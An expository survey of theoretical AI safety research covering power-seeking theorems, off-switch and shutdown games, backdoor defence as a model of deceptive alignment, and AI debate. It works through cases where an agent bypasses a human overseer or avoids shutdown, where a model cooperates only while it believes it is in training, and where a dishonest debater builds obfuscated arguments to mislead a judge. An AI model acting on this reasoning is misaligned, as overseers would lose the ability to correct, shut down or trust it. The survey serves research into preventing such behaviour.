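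In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) start from the goals that training might produce. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and that everything it does in training is optimal for that goal. Usually many goals are consistent with the same training behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

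Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in an unfamiliar state, where it can either shut down or carry on. From here it cannot reach any state that it visited in training, so permuting the rewards of the states it can reach produces another goal that fits the training equally well. All rewards are zero or positive, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown, r₀, only once. Suppose it can also reach a state with reward r₁ and return there repeatedly, and that these visits are worth V × r₁ after discounting, with V greater than 1. If shutdown is optimal, r₀ must be at least V × r₁, so r₀ is larger than r₁. Swapping the two rewards makes carrying on worth at least V × r₀ and shutting down worth only r₁, so the agent avoids shutdown. If there are n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training, which is 90% when n is nine.

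This partly answers the objection that trained agents don't have random goals. But to turn the proportion of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar have to assume that training picks one of the compatible goals uniformly at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point, that the result replaces the idealised assumption that agents are optimal with one about training.

The assumption is strong because it implies that what the agent learned about shutdown during training doesn't help predict how it will treat shutdown in a new setting. A network that learned to accept shutdown in many familiar situations might well accept it in the next one too. CoinRun suggests that networks carry habits over like this, since the agent went where it had always gone rather than to a random new destination. That habit was the wrong one, so the game doesn't show that shutdown habits would carry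 over safely, but it does suggest that compatible goals are not equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among those they would like future work to relax or test.

### What random goals imply

The theorems so far assume that the agent cares about the states it visits. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* keeps the random goals but lets an agent care about anything, including how it got what it wanted. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and uses a number to measure how well each complete way the world could turn out would satisfy Sia's desires. Gallow assumes that this number has the same expected value for every world, that our uncertainty is symmetric around that value, and that learning the number for one world tells us nothing about any other. Each world includes the act Sia chose.

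In a one-off choice between two acts, such as calculating more digits of π or stopping to take over people's resources, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Resources might help Sia calculate more digits later, but it might also dislike the interruption, and someone who knows nothing about its desires can't rule that out. As Gallow points out, being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one, because the attempt has drawbacks.

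A bias appears when there are three or more acts. If our uncertainty about each world follows the same normal distribution, the spread of our uncertainty about the value of an act is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds that the act might bring about. A certain result gives 1, and an even chance of two results gives about 0.71. Gambles average good results with bad ones and so tend to have middling values, whereas acts with certain results are more often the best or the worst available. Sia is therefore somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In an example with three acts, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%. This doesn't particularly favour survival. If Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

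Gallow also finds that random desires favour choices that allow more choices later, which agrees with the A, B, C example. He denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or resources, though the biases may overlap in particular decisions. He finds a further bias towards preserving one's own desires, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow concludes that the biases he finds support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

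Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original idea. He drops the step-by-step rewards and discounting, and considers agents that move through a decision tree and care about the final outcome. What an agent can achieve from a given position is a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent's utilities are random, from any distribution that treats the outcomes alike, excludes no range of values and almost never leaves the agent indifferent to everything. Tarsney then compares positions in three ways:

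- Inclusion: the stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does, and at least one more. A random agent is more likely to choose the stronger position, though not certain to.
- Interiority: the stronger position extends the available lotteries in every direction, as a large increase in money or computing power might. A random agent is almost certain to choose it.
- Permuted inclusion: the stronger position contains a relabelled copy of the weaker one, as in Turner and colleagues' theorem, and something more. A random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely.

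Tarsney shows by example why the last result is weaker. Going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the upward lottery into the first downward one, so going down offers a relabelled copy of the upward lottery plus an extra lottery. But the third outcome has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second. Each direction has a 50% chance, because the extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

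Survival usually counts as more power because it adds to the outcomes an agent can bring about without removing any. An agent that stays alive can do nothing, which leads to whatever would have happened if it had died, and it can normally do other things too. Free information is similar, since an agent can always ignore it. If a stronger position expands the set of achievable outcomes in every direction, an agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

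Tarsney finds a bias towards survival and Gallow doesn't, and much of the difference comes from what they count as an outcome. Living idly and dying lead to the same outcome only if the description leaves out whether the agent lived. In Gallow's detailed worlds they are different outcomes and an agent might prefer either, so neither set of options includes the other. Tarsney's model fits an agent that cares only about the final number of paperclips, while Gallow's better fits one that also cares about keeping promises along the way. Neither theorem shows which kind of agent training will produce.

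Tarsney expects the result to be of limited use for prediction. Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and he proves that no convergent notion of power ranks every pair of options. He thinks prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which matters because these agents are also the most dangerous.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets a more hostile test by changing how the model represents shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move about freely but which it can never leave. The states stand for harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there over staying in the rest of the environment. Anyone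 who accepts this has an easy solution to the shutdown problem, which is to build Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, but that means admitting that counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

The reply seems right, and it damages the argument because the number of states depends on the modeller. Splitting shutdown into a thousand harmless states reverses the count without changing anything that matters outside the machine. An agent that cared about its effects on the world would have no reason to prefer one of these states to another. To keep the conclusion, a defender needs a reason to count only the differences that real agents are likely to care about, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

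Thorstad also objects that permuting an agent's values reveals little about how it will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him prefer robbing her, and adding blackmail and murder as options would create many more permutations that favour crime. Neither change makes it more likely that he would have become a criminal. The 70% example has the same problem.

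The theorems also prove less than the argument for catastrophe needs. An agent with the power to achieve many goals may use it to benefit people, and one that tends to resist shutdown isn't necessarily willing to disempower humanity to avoid being shut down. Thorstad's own optimism rests on weaker evidence. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused and explained why. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer to a hypothetical question, but not that it would act on it.

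### Will a robot let people switch it off?

In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about shutdown that doesn't involve counting goals, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines how much it supports. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. It can also try to prevent this, which lowers the probability to f, or press the button itself, which raises it. If the agent expects to do better with the button unpressed, it will reliably choose to prevent the pressing. For an agent that maximises expected value, this follows because prevention gains (g − f)(U − P), where U is the value of continuing and P is the value of shutdown. The gain is positive whenever U is greater than P.

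The theorem assumes that the agent cares what it does to the button only because of the consequences. If tampering itself lowered the agent's utility by c, the agent would tamper only when (g − f)(U − P) exceeded c. A large enough dislike of tampering would prevent it, but a designer would have to ensure that the agent acquired this dislike and that nothing ever outweighed it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a different setup. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are, so the human's decision to press the off switch gives it useful information. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

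Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6, and −8 otherwise. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's options are then worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8
- Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A robot can't lose by deferring to a human who always stops bad actions and permits good ones. If the action's value is U, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the average of U (the value of acting without deferring) or 0 (the value of switching off). The robot gains by deferring if it thinks the human might permit the action but might also stop it.

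Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

The value of deferring falls below 2.8, the value of acting, when e is greater than 3.2/9.2, or about 0.35. A robot that expects a higher error rate than this will bypass the human, which is the right choice given its beliefs. The limit depends on how confident the robot is. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 9.1 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, so it stops deferring if it expects the human to err more than about 4% of the time.

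The robot has a reason to bypass people only if they sometimes stop actions that would have been good for them. If the human wrongly stops good actions at rate a and wrongly permits bad ones at rate b, deferring in the original example is worth 6(1 − a) − 3.2b. A human who never uses the switch has a = 0 and b = 1, so deferring to them is worth 2.8, the same as acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original analysis assumed normally distributed beliefs and a particular formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes therefore does not depend on the original assumptions.

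Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, changed how the human communicates. A human with limited rationality sends signals about their preferences, and the robot uses these to choose an action. They found that the robot still leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. The example shows why. If the robot is sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − e), so deferring is never better, and any chance of error makes it worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the setting to a robot that receives an explicit shutdown command and can block or cause its own shutdown.

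Uncertainty is necessary for deference only if the robot's sole aim is to do what it thinks the human would want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) generalises the off-switch game, which is the special case that ends after one decision. In the general game, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to act by itself or ask for oversight, and it learns from rewards when to ask. Its incentive to defer comes from those rewards rather than from built-in uncertainty about what the human values. The agent could therefore defer even while certain of those values, but only if its designers had arranged the rewards so that it learned to.

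The most serious problem for the original result arises when the robot's model of human values is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios in which errors in the reward function remove the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the game, a robot learns what a person values while helping them.

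The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, but a programming error makes the robot put this at 0.99. The human errs 5% of the time, and the robot knows this. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.82 and deferring about 9.40, so it acts. At the true probability of 0.6, acting is worth 2.8 and deferring 5.54. The robot is trying to help and its reasoning is valid, but its misplaced confidence leads it to bypass the person who could have corrected the error.

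An off switch is most useful when designers have made a mistake, so a guarantee that assumes they haven't is of limited value. Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, shutdown might depend only on one small module working correctly, which engineers could check, rather than on the robot's whole model of human values being right. He also describes difficulties with some simple ways of building such systems.

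Even with a correct model and a perfectly rational human, the robot may have reason not to defer if it knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, gives the robot and the human private observations. They still want the same thing and both know the rules.

In an invented example, a robot proposes to delete a folder. Only the robot can see whether there is a backup, and only the human knows whether the folder is important. There is a 50% chance that a backup exists and, independently, a 50% chance that the folder is important. Deletion is worth −20 if the folder is important and has no backup, and +10 otherwise. If the robot always waits for the human's decision, the human permits deletion when the folder is unimportant. When it is important, deletion would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, so the human stops it, which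 is worth 0. Always waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average.

They can do better if the robot deletes the folder at once when there is a backup and waits only when there isn't. The human then knows that a waiting robot has found no backup, and permits deletion only if the folder is unimportant. This plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and no other plan in this game is worth more. So under the best plan, the robot bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. If the human could see the backups too, always waiting would also be worth 7.5, and the robot would gain nothing by bypassing the human.

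## Backdoor defence: from an artificial class of functions to a natural one

In the shutdown theorems, the modeller decides what the agent wants and believes. Developers of real AI systems have to infer this from behaviour, but a system could cooperate only while it saw signs that it was still in training. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors named this possibility deceptive alignment.

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers, and normally on almost all others. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) treat deceptive alignment as a kind of backdoor. The original model stands for a fully cooperative AI, the backdoored model for a deceptive one, and the trigger for a situation, rare in training, where the deceptive AI stops cooperating.

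Christiano and colleagues also used proofs to search for natural instances, which are cases that have the property a proof established but that people study or use for unrelated reasons. They first built an artificial class of functions that is easy to defend and hard to learn, and then looked for an ordinary class like it.

### The game

Other researchers have shown that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone will reveal. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask the defender only to decide whether a particular input is a trigger, given a complete description of the model. This suits the analogy, because a developer can check each input to a deployed AI as it arrives.

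Every function in the game takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. The functions come from a representation class, which is a set of functions together with a way of writing them down, such as decision trees or circuits. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from the class and a distribution D over inputs.
2. A random draw from D supplies the trigger, x*.
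3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can also see what the function outputs on random inputs from D. It then accepts or rejects.

The defender should accept f and reject f*, and it wins by default if it receives an f* that breaks the rules. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The guarantee is therefore worst-case over original functions and distributions, but average-case over triggers.

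The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger, because otherwise the defender can be left guessing. Suppose the class consists of the functions that output 1 on a single string and 0 on all others, and D is uniform. If the attacker could see the trigger x* first, they could let f output 1 on x* and f* output 1 on some other random string. These functions disagree on only two inputs. Whichever function the defender receives, it outputs 1 on one random string, and the input that comes with it is random and unrelated, so the defender can do no better than guess. In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor instead of inserting one. An attacker who could choose the trigger would have the same advantage, because they could use the string on which f outputs 1 as the trigger.

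Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to f first. The random trigger will almost certainly be a string on which f outputs 0, so f* has to output 1 there, and only one function in the class does. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1. With 20-bit strings, the defender then loses about one game in a million.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the random trigger is the flaw in their analogy. The network's architecture and training data determine when a deceptive AI stops cooperating, not anything like a random draw. But the defender can't win without some restriction on the attacker, so a more realistic version of the game would need another assumption in place of the random trigger.

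### What a defender with unlimited time can do

How small ε must be depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them. A class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class of functions that single out one string has a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two different strings. The class of all functions that depend only on the first ten bits has a VC dimension of 1,024, because it allows any combination of outputs for the 2¹⁰ possible patterns of those bits.

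The VC dimension also determines roughly how many examples a learner needs. In the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner sees random inputs from D with an unknown function's outputs on them. It must produce a hypothesis that, with high probability, is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs from D. A PAC learner for a class must do this for every function in the class and every distribution.

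Christiano and colleagues proved that defence depends on the same number. If the VC dimension is d and the defender has unlimited computing time, its best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity between two fixed multiples of dε. Defence is therefore reliable when ε is small compared with 1/d. For d = 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, their bounds put the best chance of winning between 98.5% and 99.95%. Once ε reaches 1 in 999, an attacker can hold the defender to 50%. To do this, the attacker concentrates D on a shattered set and chooses the outputs of f by tossing coins. Flipping the output at the trigger gives another function in the class whose outputs also look like coin tosses, and no amount of analysis can tell the two apart.

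When ε is smaller, the defender can usually predict the output of the original function, f, on the input it receives. If the function it has gives a different output, the input is probably a trigger. That function may not be f, but it agrees with f almost everywhere, so the defender can learn a prediction rule from random examples of it and use the rule to predict f.

With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the defender draws about 200,000 examples. A method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 then predicts the output on a new random input with an error rate of at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%. But there is up to a 20% chance that at least one example falls where f and f* disagree, which could spoil the prediction. Fewer examples would reduce this risk but make the predictions less accurate. The defender instead repeats the procedure a few thousand times with new examples and takes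 a majority vote. Spoiled samples are then extremely unlikely to affect as many as a quarter of the votes. Repetition helps less with ordinary prediction errors, because some inputs may be hard to predict whatever examples the defender draws. The defender's chance of losing is therefore at most 1.5% from these errors, plus a tiny contribution from spoiled samples.

The method works because a small ε forces the attacker to choose a strange function, and relearning tends to replace it with a more ordinary one. An appendix to the full version of the paper proves a similar result without learning. The defender picks a nearby function at random, with probability falling exponentially with its distance from the function it received, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the threshold is still proportional to 1/d, so this scaling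 doesn't depend on the details of the vote.

The vote is less reassuring about deceptive alignment. It may work only because the trigger is random, so new samples tend to miss it. And if ordinary training has produced a deceptive AI, training a replacement in much the same way could easily produce another. Christiano and colleagues see similar problems with choosing a nearby function, though they consider that approach more promising.

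### Limits on computing time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), some defence wins with confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. If a class has a polynomial-time PAC learner, the defender can use it in the vote, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

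A class built for the purpose refutes the converse, that every efficiently defendable class is efficiently learnable. It uses an enormous table filled with the results of coin tosses. Each function has an n-bit key, and its output on x is the table entry whose address is the key followed by x. The outputs have no pattern, so a learner can't use examples to predict the outputs on other inputs unless it finds the key, and for n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ keys to search. Defence is trivial because any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid f* and the defender wins by accepting everything.

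Christiano and colleagues altered the class because a defender's win isn't very interesting when the attacker has no legal move. Each function now has one exception, a string for which its description states the output directly. The attacker can always insert a backdoor by making the trigger the exception. The defender reads the description and rejects the input if it is the exceptional string. Learning is as hard as before, because the random table still determines all the other outputs.

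The table has 2²ⁿ entries, far too many to store. The proof therefore either treats the table as an idealised hash function that every program can consult, or accepts functions that no computer can evaluate efficiently. One could replace the table with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, but two keys might then give nearly the same function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that some version of this works, but haven't proved it.

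This class is enough to refute the claim that defence always requires learning, though Christiano and colleagues themselves call it "somewhat contrived".

Boolean circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and they are essentially as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues proved that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that an efficient program can obfuscate circuits, much as described earlier, so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with identical behaviour.

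In the proof, the attacker changes the function's output on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, and a polynomial-time defender still does hardly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing time would win almost every time, because the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial in n. The polynomial-time defender therefore fails because it lacks the time to extract the information it already has.

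The argument uses an intermediate circuit, built like the backdoored one but with the correct output at the trigger. This circuit behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored circuit in only one stored bit, and the correct value of that bit looks random without the original's secret key. Telling the original from the backdoored circuit would require telling the intermediate circuit from one of them, which no efficient observer can do.

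Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers already struggle to understand how networks work. A defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger, so Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games in which the defender knows more about how the function was made, as a developer does after watching the whole training process.

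### Decision trees

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches left or right according to that bit's value, until it reaches a leaf labelled 0 or 1. Decision trees are a natural class because statisticians and programmers use them for many purposes unrelated to backdoors.

If inputs are uniformly random, a very simple defence works for trees with at most s leaves. The defender follows the input down the tree, counts the different bits that the tree checks, and rejects if the count is so high that 2^(−count) is at most δ/s. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender rejects if the tree checks 17 or more bits.

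An honest tree seldom causes a false alarm. A random input reaches a leaf behind k checks with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs reach any particular leaf behind 17 or more checks. The tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so together they receive at most 1% of inputs.

Suppose the original tree checks k bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree checks k*. Any input that matches the trigger on all these bits reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the trees disagree on it too. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of the total, and their share can't exceed ε. The proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is one in ten billion here, so k + k* must be at least 34. Because the trigger is random, k is at most 16 in at least 99% of games. In those games k* is at least 18, and the defender correctly rejects.

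This takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no examples, whereas the known learning algorithms generally need at least as many examples or queries as there are input bits. But the result is weaker than the one for the artificial class. It was unknown whether an efficient algorithm could learn small trees from uniform random examples alone, but one exists for learners that can choose which inputs to query. A defender who holds the tree can answer these queries by running it, so the voting method already gave an efficient defence. The new defence shows that defending trees can be much faster than learning them, but learning them may also be feasible.

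The uniform-input assumption is a serious limitation because it treats every bit as an independent fair coin toss, while neighbouring words in a sentence or pixels in a photograph depend heavily on one another. Suppose the first 20 bits of each input are all the same as one another. A tree that checks all 20 may send half its inputs to a leaf that takes 20 checks to reach, and the defender would then reject half of all honest inputs.

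One could fix this by measuring how often inputs reach each leaf instead of counting checks, but the other half of the proof has a similar problem. Suppose that about half of all inputs have only bit 1 set, the others have only bit 2 set, and one in a billion has both. A tree that outputs bit 1 and a tree that outputs the opposite of bit 2 each check a single bit, yet they disagree only when both bits are set. The proof requires that when two leaves are each reached often, inputs that reach both are also fairly common, which independence guarantees. Correlated inputs therefore need a new proof, although this example doesn't defeat the defence, because a random trigger would almost never have both bits set. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even when inputs aren't uniform.

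Learning theory gives some reason for caution about this. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) discusses formulas that join several ANDs with ORs. If each variable appears at most once, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the formula from uniformly distributed examples. But an algorithm that learned these formulas efficiently under every distribution would imply an efficient algorithm for all polynomial-size formulas of this type, including those that repeat variables, and that seems out of reach.

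The method may matter more than the result about trees. The defender looks at how the tree computes one output, without trying to relearn the function. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. They expect that a monitor would carry over well from the game to real deceptive alignment if it could recognise the mechanism by which a deceptive AI works out whether it is in training. However, they have few examples of mechanistic defences.

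### The open problem

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists a stronger version of the tree result among the open problems for *The Alignment Project*, its international fund launched in 2025. The list, *Computational Complexity Theory*, asks for a natural representation class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable, and describes this as a central theoretical challenge. The problem still appears to be open in late 2026.

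Christiano and colleagues proposed a candidate class, Boolean circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with n. These are equivalent to polynomial-size Boolean formulas. No efficient algorithm can learn them if computing discrete cube roots, a number-theoretic problem, is hard. No one has yet found an efficient defence for them.

Thomas Read found an example that defeats one possible defence for formulas, which is to check whether any gate receives a combination of inputs that would be very unlikely for a random string. For four bits, the original formula is "x₃ AND x₄". The backdoored one also outputs 1 when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1, so the two disagree only on the string 1110. With n bits, the extra condition is that the first n − 1 bits are all 1. If the formula checks this directly, the result is almost always 0, so the defence can flag a 1. But someone can rewrite the formula so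 that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, and a defence would have to undo that rewriting first.

Decision trees are another possible candidate if the inputs can have any distribution. According to *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026), the algorithm that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989 learns a tree with s leaves under any distribution in time n^O(log s). For trees of polynomial size, this grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) derives lower bounds on learning time from the assumed difficulty of learning with errors, a problem about noisy linear equations on which much recent cryptography relies. These bounds apply even to learners whose hypothesis isn't itself a tree, which Christiano and colleagues' definition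 also allows. A bound that excluded polynomial time for polynomial-size trees would provide half of what UK AISI is looking for. The other half is an efficient defence that works for every distribution, and the method of counting checks does not provide one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) changes the setup so that the attacker can influence a model only through the labels of some training data. These labels depend on a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. If training installs the backdoor, the model has learned the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can then recover the rule by running the same training, and an attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's recovery rose together when the rule was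 learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This is consistent with the theorem about circuits, where the attacker writes the function directly, but it suggests that the theorem depends on giving the attacker that power. However, Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, and treats finding them as a separate problem. With a deceptively aligned AI, finding even one trigger might be the hardest part.

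In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a defender that sees only the model's outputs and uses them to compute a replacement answer that is accurate on average, without trying to detect triggers. They prove that this works efficiently if the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. These are natural classes, but it would be hard to show that the correct answers to most questions people ask an AI have such a simple form.

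UK AISI also asks whether it would help to model a network as a small circuit that calls subroutines nobody fully understands. Encryption usually requires large circuits, so this assumption might rule out the obfuscated constructions that make defence impossible in general.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a move away from games like this one and towards the work mentioned earlier on estimating a network's outputs from its parameters. Christiano left ARC in 2024 and has since returned as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training and use them to predict when that behaviour will change. One of his examples is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Such predictions wouldn't require the trigger to be random. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its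 most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

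## Debate theorems and the search for realistic conditions

The open problem about backdoors is to find a natural class of functions with a property that researchers have proved only for an artificial one. Research on AI debate has a similar gap. Its theorems show that a weak judge can supervise much more capable AI systems under certain conditions, but it isn't clear how many real questions meet those conditions.

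### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and then the two take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this zero-sum game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can settle whether this is true.

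One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. If Alice says there are 80,000, she must also give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

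Irving and colleagues' theorem generalises this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer after polynomially many statements. If the judge could only check a single AI's answers, the class would be NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

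The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. *AI safety via debate* notes that no practical system can play optimally, and calls the hope that nearly optimal debaters would be honest "far from a solid argument". *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate. If a circuit with a million gates can compute the answer, about 23 bits are enough. This bound covers the judge's work but not the computation the debaters need to play well.

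### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of the game with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them, but they found no way to stop a dishonest debater from building a long argument that contained a fatal flaw when neither debater knew where the flaw was.

A debater can pick a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and supports their answer, then repeat this many times. If the answer is wrong, many of the sub-claims will probably be false, which is enough to support almost any conclusion, but the debater doesn't know which ones.

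A simple example uses a number that is the product of two enormous primes. Quick tests show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is believed to be infeasible. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. The judge hears one side defend a complicated argument and the other insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge would hear the same thing if a dishonest debater were attacking a long, correct proof.

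Irving and others had pointed out years earlier, on theoretical grounds, that optimal play can be computationally intractable. The experiments showed that people could construct obfuscated arguments in ordinary language for every physics question Barnes and Christiano were studying, and that these arguments looked much like honest ones. The difficulty might have seemed contrived in the factoring example, but it also arises in natural cases.

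Before this, Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion with a human-understandable argument, even an impossibly long one. They now thought that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong. Researchers therefore needed theorems that held for an honest debater with limited computing power.

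In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. Debaters can avoid writing it all out by splitting it into smaller and smaller claims and exploring only some of them, but this makes obfuscation possible again.

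### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. A prover answers the question and breaks it into sub-claims. An estimator only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The debate has four steps:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer at random with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches its own.
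2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims. The protocol draws their answers from these and combines them by an agreed rule, such as a majority vote. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference is in the other direction.
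4. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it. At the bottom, a human judges the remaining claim, and the protocol compares that judgement with the estimator's probability.

For example, if the estimator gives a claim a 50% chance but its probabilities for the sub-claims imply 90%, a prover that said "too low" gains on average 0.4 times the round's weight. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The weights grow from round to round, so an estimator that lies early and is caught later loses more than it gained.

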